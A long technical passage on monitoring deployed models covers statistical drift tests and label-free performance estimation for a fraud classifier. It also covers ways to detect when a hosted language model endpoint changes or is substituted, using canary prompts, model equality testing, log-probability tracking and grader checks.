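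The MMD depends heavily on the scale of the features. In Singh's drift experiments, which shifted ages by 5 to 20 years, the MMD detected almost no drift, while the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the drift days. However, the census data has a weighting column with values in the hundreds of thousands, and Singh does not mention rescaling when describing the data preparation. Age differences may therefore have barely affected the distances, so these results are weak evidence against the MMD itself.

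Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones:

1. Label the reference records 0 and the current records 1, in equal numbers.
2. Train a classifier on half of the combined data.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
4. Test whether that accuracy is better than the 50% expected from guessing.

If a classifier trained to tell new records from old ones labeled 540 of 1,000 held-out records correctly, the result would be significant at the 5% level. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* suggests logging the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of a p-value. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random new record a higher score than a random old one. Without drift, its expected value is near 0.5 at any sample size.

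The team should first remove dates and sequential transaction numbers, since these identify new records perfectly whether or not the data has drifted. The method also requires training a model at every check, but it lets the team inspect the records that the classifier most confidently labels as new, which often show what has changed.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many of these tests on two image datasets, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one class and made adversarial changes, with 10%, 50% or all of the images affected. They tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% level and averaged over five random splits. They ran the MMD only up to 1,000 images because of its cost. Their average detection rates include these:

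| What the test compared | Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS on each pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The model's class probabilities | KS on each probability | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Pixels compressed by an untrained network | MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old against new images | Trained classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

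The best method used the outputs of the monitored model. A fraud team can do the same by running a KS test on the fraud score, which takes almost no extra work because the score is already in the logs. Small changes were harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the method detected 84% of shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected one in ten.

A score compresses many features into one number, so some shifts leave its distribution unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues expected such shifts to be rare unless someone arranged them, and they did not propose the method as a defence against deliberate attacks. Their images also have hundreds or thousands of closely related pixels, unlike a table of payment features. In simulations with numerical features, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found that separate KS tests detected changes in the mean so well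 that its trained alternatives could not do significantly better.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A 5% significance level means a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If a company tests 200 features every day, it should expect 10 false alarms a day when nothing has changed.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here $0.05/200 = 0.00025$. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, even if the features are related, but real drift becomes harder to detect. In the payment example, the chi-square threshold rises from 7.8 to about 19.2, so the same shift reaches it after about 570 payments instead of 233.

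The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\alpha$$

It then flags the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. DataEval's *Drift Detection* explains that this allows an expected fraction of the flagged features to be false positives, while Bonferroni limits the chance of even one. The less strict procedure suits a daily list that an analyst will review, but a monitor that wakes an engineer at night needs Bonferroni.

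Singh's paper reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its tables give identical counts with and without the correction at every batch size. It also gives the corrected significance level for 14 features as about 0.007, but $0.05/14$ is about 0.0036. Even without the correction, the KS test raised alarms on an average of less than 0.5 days in 30, although a single exact test at the 5% level should do so on 1.5 days. The study is therefore useful as a warning about the stability index in small batches, but not as evidence about corrections.

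Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests every day. A monitor with a 5% daily chance of a false alarm will still raise false alarms on about 18 days a year. False alarms also accumulate if the team adds new payments to one growing sample and checks the p-value each morning, because an ordinary test is valid only when it is run once, at a sample size fixed in advance.

A sequential test allows continuous checking. Suppose the team tolerates missing merchant codes in at most a share $p_0$ of payments. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the code is missing from payment $t$ and 0 otherwise. The monitor starts with $W_0 = 1$ and updates it after each payment:

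$$W_t = W_{t-1}\bigl(1 + \lambda(e_t - p_0)\bigr)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed number between 0 and $1/p_0$. While the true share stays at or below $p_0$, the expected value of $W$ does not grow, and the probability that $W$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check $W$ after every payment and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. This method usually takes longer to detect a rise above $p_0$ than a test planned for a single date.

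*Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) applies a related method, sequential changepoint analysis, to a classifier's confidence. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies a sequential test to the model's average loss, or risk. It raises an alarm only when that risk rises too far above its original level, so changes in the inputs that do little harm to performance don't trigger it.

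All of these calculations assume that the observations are independent. Payments from the same weekend or sales campaign resemble each other, so a sample of 10,000 may contain much less information than 10,000 independent payments would. The actual false-alarm rate is then higher than the nominal one. The team can estimate it directly by comparing past weeks of its own data with each other.

### Whether input drift predicts lost accuracy

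A drift alarm can correctly detect a shift that does not harm the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested a model on photographs of objects from angles absent from its training data. The drift tests clearly detected the shift, but the model's accuracy did not fall. They also found a harmless shift in the standard split of the handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training and test sets differed with a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$.

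On the fraud data in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, an input monitor would also have raised alarms about a model whose performance had not dropped significantly.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, built a monitor that separates harmful shifts from harmless ones by measuring disagreement between predictive models. Models that fit the training data equally well tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on inputs where that data doesn't determine the answer, so growing disagreement is a better sign of failure than a change in the inputs alone. They report few false alarms under harmless shifts on standard benchmarks and a large hospital dataset.

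Deployed models need monitoring even if they are retrained often or designed to withstand drift. Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues, in *Matchmaker*, studied two models in service at a large cloud provider and found accuracy drops of up to 40% despite frequent retraining. *When to Trust a PFN* tested a version of TabPFN (a pretrained model for tabular data) whose training included simulated gradual change. Among the datasets with harmful shifts, this version improved accuracy on only two, by 3.8 and 3.0 percentage points. Both gains are smaller than the paper's noise margin of about 4.8 points, and elsewhere this version's accuracy fell by more than that margin.

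### Error detectors when labels arrive

Once labels arrive, the team can monitor the model's errors directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks the error rate $p_t$ over the first $t$ labelled predictions and its standard error:

$$s_t = \sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{t}}$$

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's error rate $p_t$ and its standard deviation $s_t$, and keeps their values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from when $p_t + s_t$ was lowest. It gives a warning when $p_t + s_t$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and reports drift at $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. The method needs only a few stored numbers, but it assumes independent errors and does not correct for checking the same limit thousands of times. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) finds flawed statistical guarantees in many older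 change detectors.

For rare outcomes, which errors are tracked matters more than which detector is used. In the original fraud example, 1% of payments are fraudulent and the model flags 80% of frauds and 2% of genuine payments, so the overall error rate is 2.18%. Suppose DDM reaches its minimum after 10,000 payments and the model then stops catching any fraud. The error rate on new payments rises only to 2.98%, because false alarms on genuine payments make up most of the errors. DDM would need roughly 6,500 more labelled payments to report drift. If it tracked only fraudulent payments, the error rate would jump from 20% to 100%, and DDM would report drift after 11 more frauds, or about 1,100 payments.

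ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and divides it at many points into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$. If the two average error rates differ by more than a limit, it discards the older data and reports a change. In the basic version published by Bifet and Gavaldà in 2007, the limit is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

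where $\delta$ controls false alarms. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so the team does not have to choose its length, and a compressed version of the window keeps memory use low.

With 5,000 payments on each side and $\delta = 0.002$, the limit is 5.8 percentage points. A refinement that uses the variance of the errors lowers it to about 2.1 points. Neither would detect the 0.8-point rise in the example. With 100 fraud cases on each side, the basic limit is 36 points, far below the 80-point rise from 20% to 100%.

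A model can also fail for one group of customers while its average performance hardly changes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests for shifts within subgroups, using labelled data from before and after the change. In simulations, its method detected these shifts more often than MMD and another kernel test. It identified the affected subgroup less reliably, with 74% accuracy when outcomes had changed and 42% when inputs had changed.

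Error detectors rely on labels that arrive soon and represent all payments. If labels take 90 days, an alarm reflects the model's performance three months ago. Blocked payments may never get a label. In three of Leest and colleagues' seven focus groups, practitioners said that their systems' interventions hid the outcomes they needed to validate the model.

### Estimating performance without labels

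Until labels arrive, a team can estimate a model's performance only by assuming that something has stayed the same. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) says this is also true of its own method, since such estimates are feasible only with additional constraints on the shift.

#### Calibrated confidence

Confidence-based estimation assumes that the model's scores are calibrated. Among payments with a score $S$ of 0.3, for instance, 30% should be fraudulent:

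$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s) = s$$

If the model's scores are calibrated, the expected number of frauds in any group of payments is the sum of their scores. For example, if the model flags 278 of 10,000 payments and their scores average 0.288, about 80 of them should be fraudulent. Summing the scores of the unflagged payments gives the expected number of missed frauds. The team can use these counts to estimate precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall, the share of frauds that the model flags. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for binary classifiers.

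Raw scores are often not probabilities. The example system flags payments that score above 0.90, but only 29% of them are fraudulent, so the team must first fit a calibration curve to labelled data, and that curve must remain valid afterwards. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which applies the idea to safety classifiers, states that the identity behind the estimate holds "within calibration, not through drift".

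A model's confidence is especially hard to trust on unfamiliar inputs. Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, measures each input's distance from the training data and counts the most distant inputs as errors, however confident the model is. This cautious rule could underestimate the accuracy of a model that handles new inputs well.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that the simplest estimator, average confidence, beat more complex ones in many synthetic tests with covariate shift, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. The tests don't cover the harder situation in which the relation between features and fraud changes.

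#### Reweighting labelled data

Importance weighting starts from old payments with known labels. It gives more weight to those that resemble current ones:

$$\widehat{L} = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}, \qquad w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{cur}}(x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Here $\ell$ measures the model's error on one payment. A classifier that separates old from new records can supply the weights. If it gives a record a probability $c$ of being new, and the two sets are the same size, the weight is $c/(1-c)$. The method assumes covariate shift and needs old examples of every kind of payment that now appears. If only three old payments resemble the payments for a newly popular product, those three will determine much of the estimate.

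*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidence-based estimator that adapts to covariate shift and works for any measure derived from the confusion matrix, the table of correct and incorrect predictions by class. Several of its authors work at NannyML, which develops monitoring software, and so do some who worked on both confidence studies above.

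The 2026 experiments by Leest and colleagues show how much the assumption matters. The researchers used a model that predicted which users of a music service would leave. They increased the share of less active users in the data, which is a real change in customers, and set the activity features to zero for a random half of the records, as a failed join would. They then compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches each new record to an old one and assumes that the old label still applies. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

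| Simulated change | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the kind of change it assumed, but for the other kind it did worse than assuming that performance had not changed. After the failed join, importance weighting treated active users with a false zero as inactive, and so overestimated how many would leave. When both changes occurred together, neither method beat the assumption of no change.

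The "no change" column also shows how far the F1 score actually moved. It moved least when both changes occurred, even though the inputs had shifted most in that case, possibly because the two effects partly cancelled out. Leest and colleagues propose recording which pipeline steps have failed and reproducing those faults on labelled data. In their experiments with simulated faults, treating faults separately from changes in the customers generally improved the estimates.

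#### Label shift from a confusion matrix

If only the frequency of fraud has changed, the team can calculate the new fraud rate from the share of flagged payments. Under label shift, the model flags the same proportion of fraudulent and genuine payments as before. With $a$ and $b$ for those two proportions and $f$ for the share flagged now, the new fraud rate $\pi$ satisfies

$$f = a\pi + b(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{f-b}{a-b}$$

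With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations based on the confusion matrix. They have a unique solution only if the matrix is invertible, meaning that the model's predictions distinguish the classes well enough.

In the earlier drift example, fraud doubled and the model flagged 3.56% of payments. With $a = 0.80$ and $b = 0.02$, the formula correctly gives a fraud rate of 2%, with a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point for 10,000 payments. But the formula also gives about 2% for the unit fault and the lowered threshold, although the true rate in both cases was still 1%, because they produced almost the same share of flagged payments as the doubling of fraud did.

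*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) presents a method that allows a few features to change along with the labels but requires most features to keep their relation to the label. In tests on bank customer, COVID-19 and credit data, with simulated shifts in the labels and up to three features, it consistently estimated the accuracy gap better than a pure label-shift method and a covariate-shift method. Its error grew slowly as more features changed.

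#### How concept drift defeats these methods

Suppose the supermarket frauds described earlier make up 1% of all payments and replace genuine purchases with the same features, so $P(X)$ stays the same. The total fraud rate rises from 1% to 2%. The model flags 2% of the new frauds, the same rate as for genuine payments, so its recall falls from 80% to 41%.

None of the label-free methods detects the change. The input tests find no difference, and the classifier can't separate old from new payments. The scores keep the same distribution, so the confidence method still estimates a recall of 80%. The importance weights all equal 1, so the reweighted performance estimate matches the old performance. The model still flags 2.78% of payments, so the confusion-matrix formula returns the old fraud rate of 1%.

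### Labelling a random sample

To detect this kind of drift early, the team has to get some labels without waiting for complaints. It can select payments at random and ask the cardholders whether they made them. The resulting estimate assumes only that the sample is random and the answers are correct, whatever the type of drift.

Most payments are genuine, so the sample should come mainly from the group where the errors of interest occur. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged payments would contain about two missed frauds before the change and about 12 after it. An alarm set at seven or more missed frauds would be false in about one in 190 samples and would detect the change about 96% of the time. If checking each payment takes five minutes, the sample takes about 83 hours. A separate sample of flagged payments can measure precision, but the company would also have to ask about blocked payments.

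Rabanser and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by checking only the examples that a classifier most confidently identified as new. In their experiments, this gave a good approximation of the model's accuracy with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the full sample. This is an efficient way to judge a visible shift in the inputs, but in the supermarket example no payments look new, so only random selection would find the frauds.

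Label-free estimates can still make a random sample more precise. Let $g(x)$ be a prediction of the model's error on each of $N$ payments, perhaps from its confidence, and let the team learn the true error $\ell$ for a random $n$ of them. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

$$\widehat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(\ell_j - g(x_j)\bigr)$$

The second term corrects the average mistake in the predictions, so the estimate remains unbiased even after concept drift has left the model poorly calibrated. Good predictions reduce the estimate's variance, and therefore the number of labels needed, while poor ones increase the variance, sometimes above that of an estimate from the labelled sample alone. If the team labels a few payments every day, it can use a sequential test to check the results as they arrive.

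## Detecting a change in a language model's behaviour

The card company's assistant produces free text, so the team can't test a score for drift as it can with the fraud model. Two correct answers to the same question may share few words, and the assistant can answer the same question differently an hour later. An outside provider hosts the model and can change its weights or its serving stack (the software and hardware that run it) without notice.

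Providers typically offer fixed version names, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers have no practical way to verify that the model behind a name stays the same. They can only send requests and compare the answers with earlier ones, which requires knowing how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

### Run-to-run variation

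Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software picks a token at random with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If only two tokens are in play and their scores are one point apart, the higher one comes up 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

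A model's answers can still vary at temperature zero because the token scores fluctuate. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI hardware, 256 plus 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with the load and can change how the server groups its calculations. Successive requests may also reach different hardware. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

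Exact comparison of outputs fails even with sampling switched off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to local copies of the same two models, always taking the most likely token. The services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones.

The team can estimate this noise floor from the repeated answers in the baseline, provided it collected them over different hours and days, so that load and routing varied as they do for customers. Suppose that of 200 questions, 170 pass every time, 6 always fail and 24 pass in about 58% of runs. The average pass rate is 92%, and it varies only because of the 24 unstable questions. Its standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a fall of two points from one run to another is unremarkable.

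### Canary prompts with checkable answers

A canary prompt is a fixed prompt that the team sends on a schedule. The simplest kind has an answer that a program can check, such as a number, a date, a valid record with certain fields, or the name of the tool the assistant should call. The team sends the canaries through the same gateway and template as customers' questions, scores them with a fixed rule and stores each result separately. This method needs only the text of the answers.

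Suppose the pass rate falls from 92% to 86%. If each run used $n$ independent canaries and $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates, here 89%, then

$$z = \frac{0.92-0.86}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

With 200 canaries, $z$ is about 1.9, just short of the usual 5% threshold of 1.96, and the test would detect a real fall of this size only about half the time. With 1,000 canaries, $z$ is about 4.3, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in 100,000 comparisons.

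The formula treats the two runs as if they used different questions. If the team sends the same 200 prompts both times, it can compare them pair by pair and count only the prompts whose result changed. Suppose 16 canaries that used to pass now fail, and 4 that used to fail now pass. The pass rate has still fallen by six points, but McNemar's test for paired results gives

$$z = \frac{16-4}{\sqrt{16+4}} \approx 2.7$$

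An exact calculation gives a p-value of about 0.012, compared with 0.055 without pairing. Unpaired runs would need about 390 prompts each to reach the same $z$. Pairing helps because questions that are hard in one run tend to be hard in the other. If results in the two runs were unrelated, about 26 prompts would change one way and 14 the other, and $z$ would be 1.9 again.

Running the same 200 canary questions five times reduces random variation, but it doesn't cover as much as 1,000 different questions would. A change that affects only refunds will go unnoticed if none of the 200 concerns refunds.

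Canaries are also poor at detecting small changes. One common change is quantization, in which a provider stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. Cai and colleagues measured Llama-3-70B at 78.17% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and an 8-bit version at 77.84%. By the formula above, each run would need roughly 120,000 independent questions for a gap of that size to reach 1.96. Cost is another limit. Chauvin and colleagues report that a project called DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

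### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, including identifying prime numbers. In its well-known first figures, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Every number in that test was prime, so every question had the same correct answer.

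In their AI Snake Oil reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four models were guessing, and a test set that contained only primes had made the change in GPT-4's usual answer look like a loss of ability. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* reports that they distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do with the right prompt, from its behaviour, which is how it responds to a given prompt.

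Chen and colleagues also ran a test that included both prime and composite numbers. Their workshop paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, partly because the June version less often followed instructions to reason step by step. If half the numbers were composite, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The June result is consistent with that behaviour, but 84% is too high for guessing, so the two sides' findings do not fully agree about the March version.

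Both sides accepted that the model's behaviour had changed, and a change in behaviour alone can break an operator's application. Canary sets therefore need questions with a balanced mix of correct answers, and the team should record each answer as well as whether it was correct. With equal numbers of primes and composites, the switch Narayanan and Kapoor described would have left the pass rate near 50%, while the share of "prime" answers fell from almost 100% to almost zero.

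### Comparing the distribution of answers

A broader approach is to compare all the text a model produces, without deciding which answers are right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts that resemble the real task.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint, the address where an application reaches the model, and as many from a reference with the same settings. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date.
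3. For every two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Use these counts as the kernel in the maximum mean discrepancy, and shuffle the answers between the two sets to get a p-value.

In simulations with five open models, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical quantized or watermarked version about three times in four. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to mark text as machine-generated. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It always distinguished models from different families, but detected some swaps between Llama models only about 75% of the time.

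Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. They counted an endpoint as failing only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights in at least five of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say no audited provider saw the results before publication.

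A failed test does not mean the answers are worse. On a coding task, the measured distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Cai and colleagues found the test less reliable. On smaller models, its power to detect 8-bit quantization stayed below 20%. On larger models, its power fell to about 5%, equal to the false-alarm rate, when only one answer in five came from the quantized version. The 77.4% figure is a median over several kinds of change, so results for a particular model could still be this weak. Cai and colleagues also warn that differences in inference software can produce a positive result even when the weights are correct. A team that compares an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones avoids this problem until the provider updates its software, and the team may want to detect that update.

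Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a system that runs this kind of comparison continuously. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the answers into vectors. It then measures the energy distance between the new vectors $Y$ and the baseline vectors $X$ for each prompt:

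$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

The monitor adds up the distances, computes a p-value with a permutation test, and combines the evidence from successive checks using a sequential test. In trials on models that the researchers hosted themselves, it detected a new model family, a new version, different inference software and quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

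In November 2025, almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the model Kimi K2 triggered an alert, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. Endpoints that vary as much as DeepInfra's need a higher threshold, or the alerts become useless. After an alert in December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched hardware providers because a machine had failed. The alert was correct, although Parasail had not changed the model.

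### Tracking log-probabilities

Some providers return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These carry much more information than the sampled token alone. For example, you can read a fall in a token's probability from 58% to 53% directly from the log-probabilities, but you could rarely detect it from ten sampled answers.

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token and repeat this ten times for each of the two periods they want to compare. Their statistic is the average change in log-probability over the $n$ tokens that appear:

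$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ in each period. If the averages for three tokens change from −0.55, −1.20 and −2.30 to −0.64, −1.05 and −2.33, then $S$ is 0.09. Random splits of the data again give the p-value.

The researchers tested the method on 290 versions of five small open models, altered by fine-tuning, pruning or random noise. It achieved an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for measuring accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap, so the method's main advantage over the algebra questions is cost. Checking hourly at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities, compared with $332 with the algebra questions. The method detected even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA fine-tuning,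 which makes much smaller changes to the weights, was hard for every method to detect.

The researchers also tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with published weights. No provider confirmed any of them. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The strict threshold makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of the 37, but the data can't show whether a provider changed the weights, the software or the hardware.

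Few services allow this method. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. A test of the first token can also miss a change that only makes answers shorter.

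### Border inputs

A 2026 successor, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues), gets similar sensitivity from text alone by looking for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. The temperature formula gives odds of $e^{\delta/T}$ between two tokens whose scores differ by $\delta$. If a small change to the model turns a tie into a gap of 0.05, the split moves from 50–50 to only 51–49 at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99–1 at a temperature of 0.01. At temperatures near zero, a tiny change in the weights can therefore replace a mixture of two answers with a single one.

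The method finds these prompts by sending very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs. Each later check needs three new answers per input. If two tokens are evenly tied, all three answers will match by chance a quarter of the time, so one input alone is weak evidence. This would happen on all five inputs in only about one check in 1,000.

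On altered open models, this method had an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best of the other text-only methods reached 0.88 for $67. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

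The search found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints in a separate survey. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. Border inputs are also specific to a model, so the team may have to find new ones after a real change.

### Auditing for a substituted model

A change detector compares an endpoint with its own past, so it misses a provider that has served the wrong model from the start. For example, a reseller might charge for a large model but serve a smaller or quantized one. An audit for model substitution compares the endpoint with a trusted copy of the model the provider claims to serve. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tests how well common checks work when a provider tries to hide the substitution.

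Asking a model for its name is nearly useless. Models often named their family and developer correctly, but they gave their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction can make them give another identity. Classifiers trained on writing style identified different models with about 98% accuracy but did no better than chance at distinguishing original models from quantized ones. Among the software methods, log-probabilities gave the strongest evidence. However, this method needs a local copy of the model for comparison, and the first tokens varied across hardware even in controlled tests.

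A provider can defeat any of these checks by recognizing the test prompts and sending only those to the correct model. Test prompts are harder to recognize if they look like ordinary customer questions and change regularly. The team can keep some prompts fixed to compare results over time, and add new ones that it sends to the endpoint and the reference on the same day.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, published in October, propose a cheaper audit for relays, services that resell access to other companies' models. They repeatedly ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have stable preferences in such choices, so the answer frequencies serve as a fingerprint. The audit tests each of five questions separately and combines the p-values $p_i$ with the Cauchy combination test. With equal weights, this is

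$$C = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\tan\bigl((0.5-p_i)\pi\bigr), \qquad p \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan C}{\pi}$$

A strong difference on one question is enough to detect a change. If four questions give p-values of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005.

The audit uses 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis. Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. But for some models, the audit also rejected the correct model after a small change of settings. A relay that adds its own system prompt, a standing instruction before the user's text, could therefore fail the audit even if it serves the correct model.

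Model substitution does appear to happen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's answers for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on two benchmarks. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof that the model is genuine, because the test covers only the answers it sampled.

### Grading samples of live traffic

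Canaries and audits use the team's own prompts, so to check the answers customers receive, the team can grade a random sample each day against written criteria. People give the most trustworthy grades, but a second language model is much cheaper, so most teams will use one for all but a small part of the sample.

If a model grades the assistant's answers, the grader can change too. Suppose 90% of the assistant's answers are good, and the grader passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The measured pass rate is 87.5%. If an update makes the grader stricter, so that it passes 88% of good answers and 12% of bad ones, the pass rate falls to 80.4% even though the assistant hasn't changed.

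To catch this, the team can store a few hundred old answers with grades from people, and have the grader mark them again alongside each new sample. The stored answers do not change, so a change in their grades beyond the noise floor must come from the grader. The same set gives its current error rates. The team can then correct the pass rate with the formula that estimated the fraud rate from the share of flagged payments:

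$$\frac{0.804-0.12}{0.88-0.12} = 0.90$$

The correction assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on new answers as on old ones. People should therefore grade some recent answers each month and add them to the set. It also helps to use a grader from a different provider, or one the company hosts itself, so that a single update can't affect both models.

Live grades also depend on what customers ask. If more customers bring complicated disputes in January, the pass rate may fall even if the model has not changed. Steady canary results over the same weeks make this explanation more likely, provided the canaries cover similar questions.

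### Choosing among the methods

The table compares what each method needs and how well it has performed. The detection figures for canaries and graded traffic are calculated from the examples above, and the rest come from different experiments, so the figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Access needed | Requests per check | Detection | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary prompts | Text | 200 to 1,000 | Six-point fall: about half the time with 200 unpaired, 99% with 1,000 | Small changes, topics outside the set |
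| Model equality testing | Text from the endpoint and a reference | About 250 from each | Median power of 77% | 16-bit weights, partial substitution, different inference software |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 very short ones | Four of five kinds of change at the next check | Small temperature changes, very unstable endpoints |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10 per period | AUC of 0.915 | Most endpoints don't support it |
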